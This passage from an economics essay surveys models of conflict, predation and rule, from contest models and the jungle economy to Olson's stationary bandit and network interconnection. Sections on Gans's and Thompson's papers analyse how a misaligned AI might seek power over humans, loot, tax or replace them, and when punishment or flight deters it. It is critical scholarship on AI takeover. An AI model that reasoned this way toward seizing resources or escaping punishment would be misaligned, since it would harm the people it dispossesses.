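They also think the inverse relation between productivity and power helps explain why kings, lords and knights lived so well for much of history through coercion rather than production. The relation holds in versions of the model with more general production and contest functions. The paradox of power holds less generally. When the agents' contributions to production complement each other, or when agents dislike risk, the agent with more resources is more likely to win.

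### More members, more fighting

Fighting can also use up what new members add. *Production Conflict Models* points out that the total to be shared grows with the number of productive agents, whereas in models with a fixed prize a newcomer only adds a rival. But if every agent has 200 units and m is 1, two agents produce 200 units of goods in total. Ten agents also produce only 200, because each puts 180 of its 200 units into fighting.

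As the group grew from two to ten, the total would rise from 267 to 364 with m at 0.5, but fall from 133 to 105 with m at 2. In this simple model, adding producers increases the system's output only if m is below 1 or the members have some way to restrain the fighting. Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that forming groups tends to reduce the overall severity of conflict, although members may then fight over how to divide what the group wins.

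### Settlement and its cost

Garfinkel and Skaperdas also let the agents arm first and then decide whether to fight or divide the goods by agreement. Fighting destroys goods, so both sides can gain by settling. Suppose that war would destroy a quarter of the pool in the example with 280 and 120. Each agent could then expect 75 from war but would get 100 by agreeing to split the pool according to their chances of winning.

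Even with the agreement, each agent still puts 100 units into weapons, because having fewer would mean a worse deal. Together they spend 200 of the original 400 units on arms that nobody uses. Both would do better if they disarmed, but without someone to enforce a promise to disarm, neither can trust the other to keep it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that how much the agents arm also depends on the rule they use to divide the goods, so better rules could reduce this waste.

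Skaperdas observes that cooperation is consistent with domination. One way to understand this is that two agents may produce together in peace while one of them gets most of the output because of what it could do in a fight.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas argue that agents that care more about the future can be less willing to settle, because a war may change the balance of power for a long time, while a settlement leaves both sides to arm again. Suppose two equal agents can settle for 100 each in every period. If they fight instead, each has an even chance of winning. A war would destroy half of this period's pool, so each could expect 50 now. But the winner would take over the loser's resources and produce 400 in every later period, so each could expect 200 in each of those periods. An agent that doesn't mind risk would choose war if its discount factor were above one third.

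Patience made agents more cooperative in the repeated version of Poulshock's game with fixed payoffs, but here it gives them a reason to fight, because one war ends the rivalry. If the loser would survive and rearm, the patient agent would have much less reason to fight.

### The jungle economy

In all these examples, the taker gives something up to take from others. Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, study a society where the taker gives up nothing. They rank the agents by strength, and a stronger agent can take anything it likes from a weaker one. The model has no production, and in its basic version agents can't join forces.

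In a simple example, each person in a group needs one house. The strongest person takes the house she likes best, the next strongest takes the best one left, and so on. The result is a jungle equilibrium, in which nobody wants anything they could take from someone weaker. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that such an equilibrium exists and that, under standard assumptions, it is efficient, meaning that no other division would make someone better off without making anyone worse off.

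Economists often praise markets for being efficient in this sense, and Piccione and Rubinstein wrote partly to expose the rhetoric in that praise. A division can be efficient and still leave the weakest with the worst of everything. Their model also leaves out any production lost to domination, because the total amount of goods is fixed.

The weak get something only because the strong have limits on how much they can consume. Without those limits, the strongest agent would take everything. Piccione and Rubinstein argue that these limits are natural for basic needs but concede that a desire for ever more wealth, influence or status would need a different model.

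### An AI that holds back

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) uses the jungle model to examine an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI can always use more resources, so it would take all of them if it were stronger than every human. But it starts with no resources and no power, and Gans asks whether it would choose to become strong.

In Gans's model, gaining power costs resources, and each step up the power ranking costs at least as much as the one before. The AI compares the cost of the next step with what it could take from the next human. Suppose a hundred people hold one unit each, and overtaking the nth person costs n/50 units. The AI would stop at about the fiftieth person, because overtaking anyone stronger would cost more than that person has. If overtaking the nth person cost only n/200 units, the AI would continue until it had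 power over everyone. Gans proves that the AI will seek power over everyone whenever each person's holdings are worth more than the cost of overtaking them.

The AI must also carry out each step using only the resources it has already taken. It therefore has to start with people from whom it can get resources while using almost none of its own, perhaps by persuasion or trade. The early steps are important because an AI without the resources for them would never reach the later ones.

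Gans then reverses this result by assuming that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires such a specialist. A specialist in gaining power would become stronger than the paperclip AI that created it, would have different goals, and could take all its resources, leaving it unable to make paperclips. The paperclip AI faces the same control problem with the specialist as humans face with the paperclip AI, so it never switches the specialist on. It would still create research specialists, because these would have no power to take anything, and it would get its resources through voluntary trade.

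Gans argues that even if the paperclip AI gave the specialist the goal of handing over everything it took, the specialist could never be certain that its work was finished. It would keep itself running and keep gathering power in case it needed more, using resources that the paperclip AI wanted for paperclips.

The argument weakens if the AI can improve itself without creating a separate agent, or can make sure that its successors share its goals. Gans acknowledges that an AI that keeps its original goals as it learns would again choose to dominate, and he leaves open whether such an AI is possible. His result therefore depends on the AI being bad at controlling what it creates, and an AI that became better at this would have less reason to hold back.

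The jungle model also exaggerates the danger to both sides. In it, an agent that is even slightly stronger can take everything, using no resources beyond those it needed to become stronger. Under the ratio form with m at 1, a specialist slightly stronger than the paperclip AI would get slightly more than half of what they fought over. The AI might accept that loss if the specialist brought in enough from elsewhere. By the same reasoning, humans slightly weaker than an AI would not lose everything to it.

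### Power that wears out

The models so far treat strength as something an agent has or buys once. *Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2024) treats power as an asset that wears out, so agents have to keep investing in it. Members of several family lines inherit power, add to it and compete for a prize before the next generation takes over. The prize is one unit of resources in every period. The chance of winning follows the difference form for any number of contestants, and a parameter λ measures how decisive power is.

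Faster investment is increasingly expensive in this model, an assumption that economists call convex costs. An agent that has fallen behind therefore can't cheaply catch up in one burst. It will also have less reason to try. If an agent's chance of winning is p, a little more power is worth this much to it at the margin:

value of more power = λ × p × (1 − p)

An extra unit of power is worth most to an agent when p, its chance of winning, is one half, so agents invest most when each is closely matched with all its opponents combined. Suppose λ is 5 and one of three agents has a 60% chance of winning, while the other two have 20% each. An extra unit of power is then worth 1.2 to the leader and 0.8 to each of the others. The leader invests faster, and the gap grows. The others become increasingly discouraged, until they stop investing and their power wears away. Papazyan cites Dechenaux, Kovenock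 and Sheremeta's survey of laboratory contests as evidence that people show this kind of discouragement.

The process can end in three kinds of stable outcome. In a dictatorship, one agent has all the power. In an oligarchy, several agents are at the maximum the model allows and the rest have none. In an inclusive society, all agents have equal power, either at the maximum or at zero. The outcome depends on how the society starts. Agents that begin close together spur each other on, while an agent with a large enough early lead becomes a dictator, even if it is no better than the others at gaining power.

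Papazyan's main result is that the agents in a large society can't all stay at maximum power. With N equal agents, each has a 1/N chance of winning, so the marginal value of power to each is λ(N − 1)/N². Suppose λ is 5 and the marginal cost of maintaining power is 0.5. With eight agents, the marginal value is 0.55, so all of them maintain their power. With nine, it is 0.49, so they let their power decline. The same problem limits the number of oligarchs, because each has to compete with all the others.

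A dictatorship, by contrast, can survive in a society of any size if the model's cap on power is high enough. Each powerless agent has a tiny chance of winning, and these chances add up as their number grows, which gives the dictator a reason to become stronger. With the same numbers, and an upkeep cost that doesn't depend on how much power the dictator has, the dictator wins the prize 89% of the time. This takes 0.55 units of power against two powerless agents and 1.33 against a hundred.

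Papazyan concludes that power in large societies inevitably falls into the hands of a few unless something outside the model restrains competition. He offers this to explain the "iron law of oligarchy", which the sociologist Robert Michels proposed in the early twentieth century. But his conditions also allow an outcome in which no one holds power. A dictatorship can be stable only if the first bit of power costs the powerless more than it is worth to them. If that first bit has any cost at all, a large enough society can also be stable with everyone at zero. In the example, if it cost 0.4 per unit, twelve equal agents would all let their power fall to zero, and none would become a dictator. Papazyan regards this case as trivial, but the agents would still share the prize equally and would no longer bear the cost of power.

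The outcome also depends on how patient the agents are. Papazyan's agents live for one period, and he reports similar results for agents that look ahead but are fairly impatient. If they are extremely patient, the only stable outcome is for everyone to have maximum power, because power keeps benefiting them long after they have built it. The agents are then equal, but they give up a lot to get there. With a fixed prize, they would all be better off if they could agree to have no power at all.

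### When competition builds something

Papazyan developed his model from one with a more hopeful result, in Acemoglu and Robinson's *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (2023), which studies a contest between a political elite and the rest of society. The elite builds the state's capacity, which helps it control society but is also productive. Society can respond by building its own capacity to act together. The state stays weak if society starts out much stronger, and becomes despotic if the elite does. When they are more evenly matched, competition between them can lead to an inclusive state. According to an earlier version of the paper, *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States*, inclusive states develop more capacity than either weak or despotic ones.

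Papazyan agrees that competition favours inclusion when there are few contestants. Two equal agents have the strongest reason to keep up with each other. As their number grows, each faces more combined opposition, and the competition that kept them all strong makes most of them give up. But his agents can't form alliances. A large population acting together would be closer to the single "society" in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, and might keep a dictator in check where the same people acting separately would not.

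The two models also differ in what competition can produce. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, state capacity adds to output, so a struggle for control can expand the system as well as decide who runs it. Papazyan's main model fixes the prize at one unit per period, which rules out expansion by assumption. It can show how a few agents come to hold most of the power when they can only compete for that prize, but not whether they would still do so if they could gain more by producing. In an appendix, he lets the prize grow with the population, but he leaves investment in production to later work.

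## When does an unchallenged ruler loot, tax or build?

Papazyan's dictator wins a prize of fixed size. Real rulers mostly live off what their subjects produce, so the way they rule changes how much there is to take. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson used this to explain why a ruler who could take everything often takes only part of it.

Olson got the idea from reading about China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country, taxed it heavily and kept much of the money. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, also used his army against bandits, including a large force led by a man known as White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though he robbed them all the time and the bandits left after robbing them.

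Olson argues that a "roving bandit" has no reason to leave anything behind, since the next bandit would take it. People then stop producing what they expect to lose, and soon there is little to steal. A "stationary bandit" keeps other thieves out and takes a regular share of everyone's output. His subjects keep the rest, so they go on working and saving, and over time he collects more than he could by plunder.

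A ruler who takes a lasting share of output has what Olson calls an encompassing interest in it. If he takes a third, he also gets a third of whatever a new road or court adds. He will spend on such public goods until his last dollar raises output by three dollars, because he then gets one dollar back. He won't build a road that adds only two dollars to output for each dollar spent, although the country would gain from it.

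In the jungle economy, the weak keep something because the strong can consume only so much. In Olson's theory, the ruler leaves subjects a share because they would produce less without it. The theory doesn't rely on a limit to consumption, since rulers also want military power, prestige and more territory.

Armed groups in the eastern Congo have behaved much as Olson would predict. In *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2020) studied what they did when demand rose for coltan, a bulky mineral that miners can't hide. The groups settled at the mines, set up illegal customs posts and provided protection. Gold is easy to hide, so when demand for it rose, the groups settled in and taxed the villages where miners spent their income. He found that having a stationary bandit, whether from a militia or the Congolese army, increased welfare.

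*On the Ends of the State*, by Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, describes the reverse case. A military operation in the same region left rebels unable to keep taxing, and they began to plunder the people they had taxed. The rebels did not turn to plunder when the government negotiated with them instead.

### What the ruler takes and what he builds

McGuire and Olson (1998), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, a reprint of an article from 1996, turned the argument into a formal model. Azfar and McGuire (2001), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, restate it in a few equations. A selfish autocrat chooses a tax rate T and an amount of public goods G to make this as large as possible:

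ruler's surplus = T × Y(T, G) − G

Public goods raise the country's output, and taxes lower it because people work and invest less when they keep less. The autocrat raises the tax rate until a further increase would shrink output so much that revenue would stop growing. He spends on public goods until the last dollar spent brings in only one dollar of extra tax.

In a made-up country, output is 40 × (1 − T) × √G, where T is the tax rate and G is spending on public goods. Revenue is highest at a tax rate of 50%. The autocrat spends 25 on public goods, and output is 100. He collects 50 in tax, which leaves him a surplus of 25, and his subjects keep 50.

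Olson assumes that a democratic majority is as selfish as the autocrat and also wants to transfer money to itself. But its members also earn income in the market, so they lose more than the autocrat does when taxes reduce output. If the tax rate in the example fell from 50% to 49%, output would rise from 100 to 102 and revenue would hardly change. The autocrat would gain nothing, while a majority would earn more. The larger the rulers' share of the country's market income, the lower the tax they choose.

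| Who rules | Tax rate | Public goods | Output | Rulers' surplus | All market income after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An autocrat with no market income | 50% | 25 | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| A group earning 20% of market income | 37.5% | 39 | 156 | 20 | 98 |
| A group earning a third or more | 25% | 56 | 225 | 0 | 169 |

Rulers with a large enough stake in the market, which Azfar and McGuire call a "super encompassing interest", take no surplus and treat everyone else as well as themselves. In their example, a third of market income is enough, but this threshold depends on the formula for output.

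A group with a small stake in a country's income has far less reason to limit what it takes. Olson calculates that a lobby whose members earn 1% of that income has reason to stop taking transfers only when each dollar it gains costs the country a hundred dollars. Several such groups can therefore do more damage than a single taker with a large stake.

The link between low taxes and generous public goods is less certain than the table suggests, because a ruler who builds a lot may also tax heavily. McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, shows that heavy taxation can shrink the tax base so much that an autocrat invests more than a less greedy government would, to make up part of the loss.

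### Punishment and exit

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) applies this reasoning to a misaligned artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI that is far more capable than any human and gives no weight to human welfare. The ASI in his example has the goal of making paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own. Thompson considers four situations and argues that humans do worse in each than in the one before.

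In the first, humans can still punish the ASI. It moves first and either buys the zinc or steals it. After a theft, humans either do nothing or retake the zinc and impose a penalty, such as a fine or a limit on the ASI's computing power. Humans gain most from trade. The ASI gains most from an unpunished theft, less from trade and least from a punished theft, so it will trade if it expects punishment.

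An ASI should expect punishment if humans would lose more from its theft than from punishing it. If they would lose 10 from the theft and 3 from punishing it, they will punish. If they would lose only 2 from the theft, they won't, and the ASI will steal. Thompson compares this to the crime that societies tolerate because perfect enforcement would cost too much. But an ASI that could choose the size of its thefts would keep each one just below 3. Humans might then want to punish small thefts at a loss to deter later ones, which a game with a single theft leaves out.

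In the second situation, the ASI is too strong to punish, but equally strong ASIs control the neighbouring areas. Humans can move part of their zinc production there, and the game repeats forever. In each period, the ASI can trade, steal or "skim", which means taking little enough that people stay. Humans can do nothing, flee, or try to punish the ASI, which leaves them worse off without hurting the ASI. They lose least if they stay with an ASI that skims, more if they flee, and most if they stay with one that steals.

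The ASI gains most in a single period by stealing, but people then leave for good, and from then on it gains less than it would have by skimming. A sufficiently patient ASI therefore skims. The ASI never trades, because Thompson assumes that it would gain less from trade than from what it can still take after people have fled. He calls the result a "market for theft".

This protection depends on a neighbouring rival taking less than a local ASI that steals. Thompson assumes it would, perhaps because it needs less zinc, but he doesn't model why the rival would hold back once people had arrived. Historical evidence does suggest that being able to leave matters. Olson observes that capital often flees dictatorships for stable democracies, and that the earliest states arose mainly on farmland surrounded by deserts, mountains or coasts, where defeated tribes had nowhere to go.

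### The condition for taxing

In Thompson's third situation, humans cannot switch to a rival ASI, either because there is only one or because the rivals collude. In each period, the ASI can trade, loot or tax, where taxing means taking part of the humans' zinc and giving nothing in return. Humans would prefer trade to taxation and taxation to looting, but they make no choices in the model, and their output falls after the ASI loots them.

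Let S be what the ASI gets by looting now, s what it gets in each later period after looting, and T what it gets in each period by taxing. With a discount factor of δ, the two plans are worth:

taxing = T / (1 − δ)

looting = S + δs / (1 − δ)

Taxing is at least as good when the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives:

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The condition for skimming in the second situation is the same, with s as what remains after people have fled.

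Suppose looting is worth 100 now and 10 in each later period, while taxing is worth 40 a period. Looting brings in 60 more now but 30 less in every later period. The ASI will tax if its discount factor, δ, is at least two-thirds, which is where 90δ equals 60. If δ is 0.9, taxing has a present value of 400 and looting 190. If δ is 0.5, taxing has a present value of 80 and looting 110.

### When the ruler can replace its subjects

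If the ASI can run the seized mines itself and earn 50 a period from them, the condition becomes 50δ ≥ 60, which would require a discount factor of at least 1.2. Discount factors are below 1, so the ASI won't tax, however patient it is. Looting earns it more than taxing would in the first period and in every later one.

Thompson rules this out by assuming that s is smaller than T. He defends the assumption by comparative advantage, since the ASI's computing power may be worth more in other work than in mining. The closer s is to T, the more patient the ASI must be for the condition to hold. If it could earn 30 a period from the mines after looting them, its discount factor would have to be at least 0.86.

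Replacing people usually requires an investment first. Suppose that to replace them, the ASI must spend all 100 that it loots on machines, which then earn 50 in each later period. It can still loot without building the machines.

| Discount factor | Value of looting | Value of taxing | Value of replacing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 | 80 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 130 | 160 | 150 |
| 0.9 | 190 | 400 | 450 |

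With these numbers, the ASI loots if its discount factor is below 0.67 and taxes if it is between 0.67 and 0.8. Above 0.8, it seizes everything and builds the machines. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted ASI that humans can't punish or escape, but in this example the most far-sighted ASI also takes everything.

An ASI might also tax people for years and then replace them once machines became cheap enough. Olson compares the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than a wolf that preys on elk. But ranchers also slaughter their cattle, and they may sell the herd if they could earn more by growing crops on the land.

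### Withholding production

In the fourth situation, the ASI encounters humans only once. This might happen if many ASIs had weak claims to the same people's zinc, so that none could count on taking more later. Thompson adapts the model from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

Humans move first, producing either a surplus of zinc for trade or only enough for their own use. The ASI then steals from them, trades with them or ignores them. If it finds a surplus, it steals it, which is the best outcome for the ASI and the worst for humans. If humans have produced only enough for themselves, there is so little to steal that the ASI does better to ignore them. It can also trade, by paying in advance for zinc that humans will make later. Humans like this best, followed by being left alone.

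Suppose trading with humans is worth 40 to the ASI, and ignoring them is worth 30 because it can do something else with its time. If β is its discount factor for the wait, the ASI will pay in advance when 40β is at least 30, that is, when β is at least 0.75. People then keep their promise because the ASI would otherwise take what little they have. The ASI has to stay long enough to collect, so the encounter isn't quite a single event.

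If the ASI is patient enough, humans here get the same payoff as from trade in the first situation, and more than under taxation in the third. This contradicts Thompson's claim that each situation is worse than the one before. The contradiction arises because he now lets humans withhold production, which he did not allow when they faced a single permanent ruler. He also reverses an earlier assumption, so that the ASI now gains more from trade than from robbing people who have little left.

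An ASI strong enough to take everything could presumably also threaten people who refused to produce, but Thompson doesn't give it that option. Refusing to produce also protects only what people have yet to make, not the land they live on or the power stations they have already built.

Thompson briefly considers an ASI that needs nothing from humans but harms them as a side effect, for instance by polluting. He suggests humans could pay it to pollute less, if the deal were easy enough to define and enforce. But it is hard to see what they would pay with, or what would stop the ASI from taking the payment and polluting anyway.

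### Information, patience and security

All of these results assume that the ruler knows what each option would bring. McGuire states this assumption for his model, in which the government knows exactly how citizens will respond to its taxes. A ruler who misjudges the options may loot when taxing would serve it better. In the example without machines, an ASI with a discount factor of 0.8 would tax, but it would loot if it wrongly believed that the mines would still bring in 30 a period afterwards. Better prediction would protect people from that mistake, but it would also help the ASI find the highest tax they would bear.

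The subjects also have to trust the ruler. Olson points out that nobody can enforce an autocrat's promise not to seize property, because an autocrat by definition can overrule any judge. People who fear seizure invest less, which reduces what the ruler can tax. If their fear cut the tax take from 40 to 30, the lowest discount factor at which the ruler prefers taxing to looting would rise from 0.67 to 0.78. Distrust can therefore make the looting people fear more likely. Thompson suggests that an ASI might gain by binding itself to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, but he doesn't explain who could hold it to either.

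Thompson expects an ASI to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan, so most of its existence lies in the future. This inference is weak because a long life gives an agent more future to care about, but how much it cares depends on its goals. For example, an agent that lives for a thousand years could still loot today if its goal is to make paperclips by a fixed deadline.

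Even an agent that cares only about the distant future may want resources now if it can make them grow. In the example without machines, looting brings in an extra 60 at once but reduces tax revenue by 30 in each later period. An ASI skilled enough at producing to invest the 60 at a return of more than 50% a period would earn more than the lost tax, so it would loot even if it were perfectly patient.

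Thompson also warns that building AI systems to care only about the short term could backfire, since one that already had the power to loot would have no reason to hold back. Other researchers favour such designs because they think a short-sighted system is less likely to seek that power.

Finally, Thompson's ASI never has to worry about losing its position. If a ruler with a discount factor of 0.95 faced a 30% chance of losing power each period, its effective discount factor would be about 0.67, just too low for it to choose taxing. Olson makes the same point about kings, whose subjects had good reason to wish them a long life and an undisputed heir. The risk of losing power may also depend on how heavily the ruler taxes. CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Government as economic actor*, a chapter of an economics textbook, explains that taxing too heavily strengthens a government's opponents and shortens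 its expected time in power. This can persuade a ruler to tax less, but it may also give the ruler a reason to keep its subjects weak.

### How the subjects fare

A ruler who taxes and builds both dominates his subjects and enlarges the system they share. In the made-up country, output would be zero without public goods. The autocrat provides them, which raises output to 100, and takes half. His subjects are much better off than they would be under complete disorder, but they keep less than a third of the 169 they would have under a government that taxed only to pay for public goods.

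The autocrat's subjects can't easily fix this themselves. Azfar and McGuire prove that if an autocrat lets a region elect its own government, that government will choose not to add any taxes or public goods of its own, because the autocrat's tax is already so high. In the example, a regional government that added one percentage point of tax and spent it all on public goods would reduce people's after-tax income from 50 to about 49.

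Moselle and Polak (2001) show in *A Model of a Predatory State* that a state run for its rulers' benefit can leave output and popular welfare even lower than banditry or anarchy would. Such a state provides the public goods that raise its revenue, but people can still end up worse off after it adjusts their taxes.

A ruler may also want something other than revenue. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treats the stationary bandit much like a profit-maximiser, and offers Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Olson can partly answer the Stalin example, because he says Stalin extracted a larger share of his country's output than any earlier regime had. If he is right, Stalin's rule shows that a ruler's interest in output may do little to protect his subjects.

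The share that subjects keep depends on their freedom to work less. The autocrat in the example stops at 50% only because a higher tax would discourage work. A ruler who could watch everyone and punish idleness could take more, and at the extreme this becomes slavery. Thompson accepts that an ASI might enslave people, but argues that a patient one would still give them food, healthcare and education if that let it extract more over time. By the same reasoning, it would give nothing to people who could never produce as much as they consumed, including many who are old or ill.

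## When does the strongest member want a smaller or more closed network?

Olson's autocrat welcomes any growth he doesn't have to pay for, because he taxes the extra output and nobody is about to replace him. If a leader has rivals, though, growth may cut the leader's share so much that the leader ends up with less, or may give a rival the means to overthrow the leader later. The leader may then want to keep the system small or closed, even if the members as a whole would gain from opening it.

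### Refusing to connect

A telephone is more useful the more people it can reach, an effect economists call a network externality. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, modelled firms that sell products with this property and can choose whether to make them compatible. In their model, firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility, while firms with small networks favour it. Compatibility adds little for the large network's customers, who can already reach most people. It gives the small network's customers access to nearly everyone, and it removes newcomers' main reason for choosing the large network.

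*Connectivity in the Commercial Internet* (Crémer, Rey and Tirole, 1999; journal version 2000) extended this model to internet backbones, the companies that carry data over long distances between smaller providers. In the model, two backbones have existing customers under contract and compete for new ones. A better link between them attracts more new customers to both, but it removes the larger backbone's advantage in quality.

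This made-up example uses their equations. Network A has 40 customers, network B has 10, and another 100 people haven't joined either. These 100 people would each pay between $0 and $100 for a basic service, spread evenly across that range, plus 40 cents for every customer they could reach. Connecting a new customer costs $30.

| | No link | Full link |
|---|---|---|
| New customers who join A | 66 | 50 |
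| New customers who join B | 6 | 50 |
| A's share of all customers | 87% | 60% |
| A's profit on new customers | $2,642 | $1,500 |
| B's profit on new customers | $24 | $1,500 |
| New customers' gain after paying | $2,645 | $5,000 |

The link nearly doubles the new customers' gain and raises the two firms' combined profit from about $2,670 to $3,000. But it costs A more than $1,100, so A refuses.

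B could pay A to agree to the link. The link is worth $1,476 to B, so a payment of $1,300 would leave both firms better off. Katz and Shapiro show that firms are more likely to agree on a common standard if they can make such payments. Crémer and colleagues point out that it may be hard to write a contract that fixes the quality of a link. A could take the money and then let the link become congested.

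If A's lead is large enough, even a perfect contract won't get A to agree to a link. Suppose A had all 50 existing customers and B were a newcomer. Without a link, nobody would join B, and A would earn $3,375. With a link, the two firms would earn only $3,000 between them, so B couldn't afford to compensate A for its loss. If A had fewer than about 32 of the 50 existing customers, it would want the link without any payment.

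Crémer and colleagues prove that if connecting costs nothing, there is always a threshold lead above which the leader refuses to connect. They also find that this threshold is lower when customers place more value on reaching each other, and so would gain more from a single large network.

They then consider four backbones of equal size and find that none wants to weaken its links. A backbone that cut off one rival would gain no advantage over that rival, since both would lose access to the same number of customers, and it would fall behind the other two. If two of the four merge, the new backbone has half the existing customers. It still doesn't want to cut off both rivals, but it may want to cut off one. It must then also restrict its link to the other, which could otherwise carry traffic for the rival that was cut off.

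A leader also needs a way to keep others out. Katz and Shapiro note that any firm can veto a common standard, but one firm can build an adapter alone. In the 1960s, for example, Honeywell wrote a program that let its computers run software written for IBM's. To stop an adapter, a leader needs patents or lawsuits. Blocking one isn't always bad for everyone else, since a small firm may build an adapter mainly to take customers from the leader, and spend more on it than society gains.

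In 1998, American and European regulators investigated the merger of WorldCom and MCI, which each owned one of the four largest internet backbones. The regulators made the companies sell about half of their internet assets, so we don't know whether the merged firm would have cut off its rivals. Crémer and colleagues disclose that they had advised GTE, another backbone owner, on the merger.

The economist Nicholas Economides disagrees with Crémer and colleagues in *Economides, on the Internet Backbone* (2005). He argues that public protocols, easy entry and customers who connect to several networks at once make it very unlikely that cutting off rivals would be profitable. Crémer and colleagues had considered multiple connections and found that they changed little, because a second connection to the dominant network is expensive and one to a small network brings few extra contacts. Vanberg,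 in *Network Externalities and Interconnection Incentives* (2005), also doubts that network externalities give the largest competitor special market power, and she expects markets to do at least as well as compulsory compatibility. However, Farrell and Klemperer conclude in their survey of the field that firms, especially dominant ones, probably choose incompatibility too often.

Breaking up the leader could leave its network's members worse off if the resulting networks don't connect. *Compatibility and Market Structure for Network Goods* reports that where network externalities are strong, total surplus is highest under monopoly and falls as more firms enter.

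### Fear of replacement

A leader may also refuse growth that would raise its income if that growth would make it easier to overthrow. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the political replacement effect in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), and use it to explain why the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary resisted industry for much of the nineteenth century. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron wrote that people in Austria-Hungary came to regard the railways as "carriers of the dreaded revolution".

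In their model, a ruler taxes output and decides whether to adopt a technology that multiplies output by α. Citizens then learn how costly it would be to replace him, and they replace him if a newcomer would leave them better off. Since a newcomer always adopts the technology, blocking it gives citizens a reason to remove the ruler. But adopting it disrupts the conditions that kept him in power.

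Let μ be the ruler's advantage over challengers, and let γ, which is at least 1, measure how much more secure that advantage is if nothing changes. His chances of staying in power are:

if he adopts: ½ + μ

if he blocks: ½ + γμ − (α − 1)

A result above 1 means he is certain to stay. He adopts the technology if α times his chance of staying after adopting is at least his chance of staying after blocking. The next table uses made-up values. It sets α to 1.1, so the technology raises output by 10%, and γ to 3.

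| Ruler's advantage (μ) | Chance if he adopts | Chance if he blocks | Value of adopting | Value of blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 | Adopts |
| 0.2 | 70% | 100% | 0.77 | 1.00 | Blocks |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 | Adopts |

The ruler with no advantage adopts the technology because citizens would probably replace him if he didn't. The one with a large advantage is safe either way, so he adopts it for the extra revenue. The ruler in between is safe only as long as nothing changes, so he blocks it. With these numbers, this happens when μ is between about 0.08 and 0.41.

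An agent with an overwhelming lead should therefore have less reason to block growth than one moderately ahead, provided its lead would survive the growth. For a ruler who is certain to stay in power by blocking, a 10% increase in output is worth up to about a 9% risk of losing power. A much larger increase can also change a ruler's choice. If the technology doubled output, the ruler with μ at 0.2 would adopt it, because blocking it would leave him only a 10% chance of staying in power.

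This seems to contradict the network models, where a larger lead makes a leader more likely to refuse to connect with rivals. The results differ because the leaders make their money differently. Acemoglu and Robinson's ruler taxes everyone, so he benefits when other people produce more. Network A earns nothing from B's customers and competes with B for new ones, so it can profit from keeping B out even when its lead is too large for it to fear being replaced.

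Acemoglu and Robinson suggest several reasons why innovation might weaken a ruler. The new wealth may go to rivals, who can use it to challenge him. Opposition may arise in unexpected places, so he can no longer concentrate his forces where he expects it. He may also have come to power because he suited conditions that innovation changes. A ruler who was better at predicting others could deal with unexpected opposition more easily, but his rivals could still become richer.

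Rulers who have more to lose, such as large rents from land, are more likely to block industrialization. An educated workforce makes industry more productive and blocking it less attractive. A foreign threat can also discourage blocking, because a backward country is easier to invade. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may be why Russia's rulers changed course after losing the Crimean War.

They argue that elites fear losing power more than losing income, because an elite that kept its power could tax the new industries to recover lost income. Britain's landowners, for example, remained politically secure and accepted industrialisation even though it reduced the value of their land.

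The economic record fits this account, though loosely. On a scale where Britain's industrial output per person in 1900 is 100, Germany's rose from 8 in 1800 to 85 by 1913, while Russia's rose only from 6 to 20. German landowners opposed industry early in the nineteenth century, but their attitude changed from the 1850s as they formed an alliance with industrialists that protected their position. Foreign competition and the revolutions of 1848 may also have changed their minds.

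Acemoglu and Robinson admit that such interpretations are speculative. In their theory, both very weak and very strong rulers innovate. Without a separate measure of how secure a country's elite was, one can therefore explain any industrialisation by saying that the elite must have been either very weak or very strong.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that nobody could credibly promise to compensate rulers after they had lost power, even if industry made a country so much richer that the new industrialists could in principle have paid the old elite to accept it. Daron Acemoglu's 2003 article *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* had already developed this argument. The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain freely will agree on whatever makes the total largest and then divide the gains. But that requires someone to enforce the agreement, and no one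 can enforce it against the people who hold political power.

Suppose a leader receives 60 of a yearly total of 100, and its rival receives 40. A project would raise the total to 150 from next year, but the rival would become strong enough to insist on 70% of it. The leader would then get 45 a year and the rival 105. Both would prefer the project if the rival paid the leader 20 a year afterwards, but once it was stronger, the rival would have no reason to keep paying.

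The rival could instead pay the leader in advance, but a more patient leader would require a larger payment. If the leader's discount factor is 0.9, losing 15 every year from next year is equivalent to losing 135 now, which is more than three times the rival's current income. If the discount factor is 0.7, it is equivalent to losing 35 now, which the rival could just about afford.

James Fearon applied the same reasoning to war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). A state that expects to become weaker may attack while it still can, because the rising state can't commit to not demanding more later. Both sides would do better by agreeing on a peaceful division. An outside enforcer would solve this problem. The sides could also proceed in small steps, so that neither gains a decisive advantage at once, or leave the declining side with defences the other can't take away.

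Sometimes the leader is the one who can't make a believable promise. In one version of Katz and Shapiro's model, a sole supplier would gain if customers believed its promise of low prices, because they would expect a large network and pay more to join it. But customers know that the supplier will charge high prices once it can, so fewer of them join. The supplier may therefore earn more if a competitor enters the market. This advantage disappears if the supplier can commit to a certain output before customers buy.

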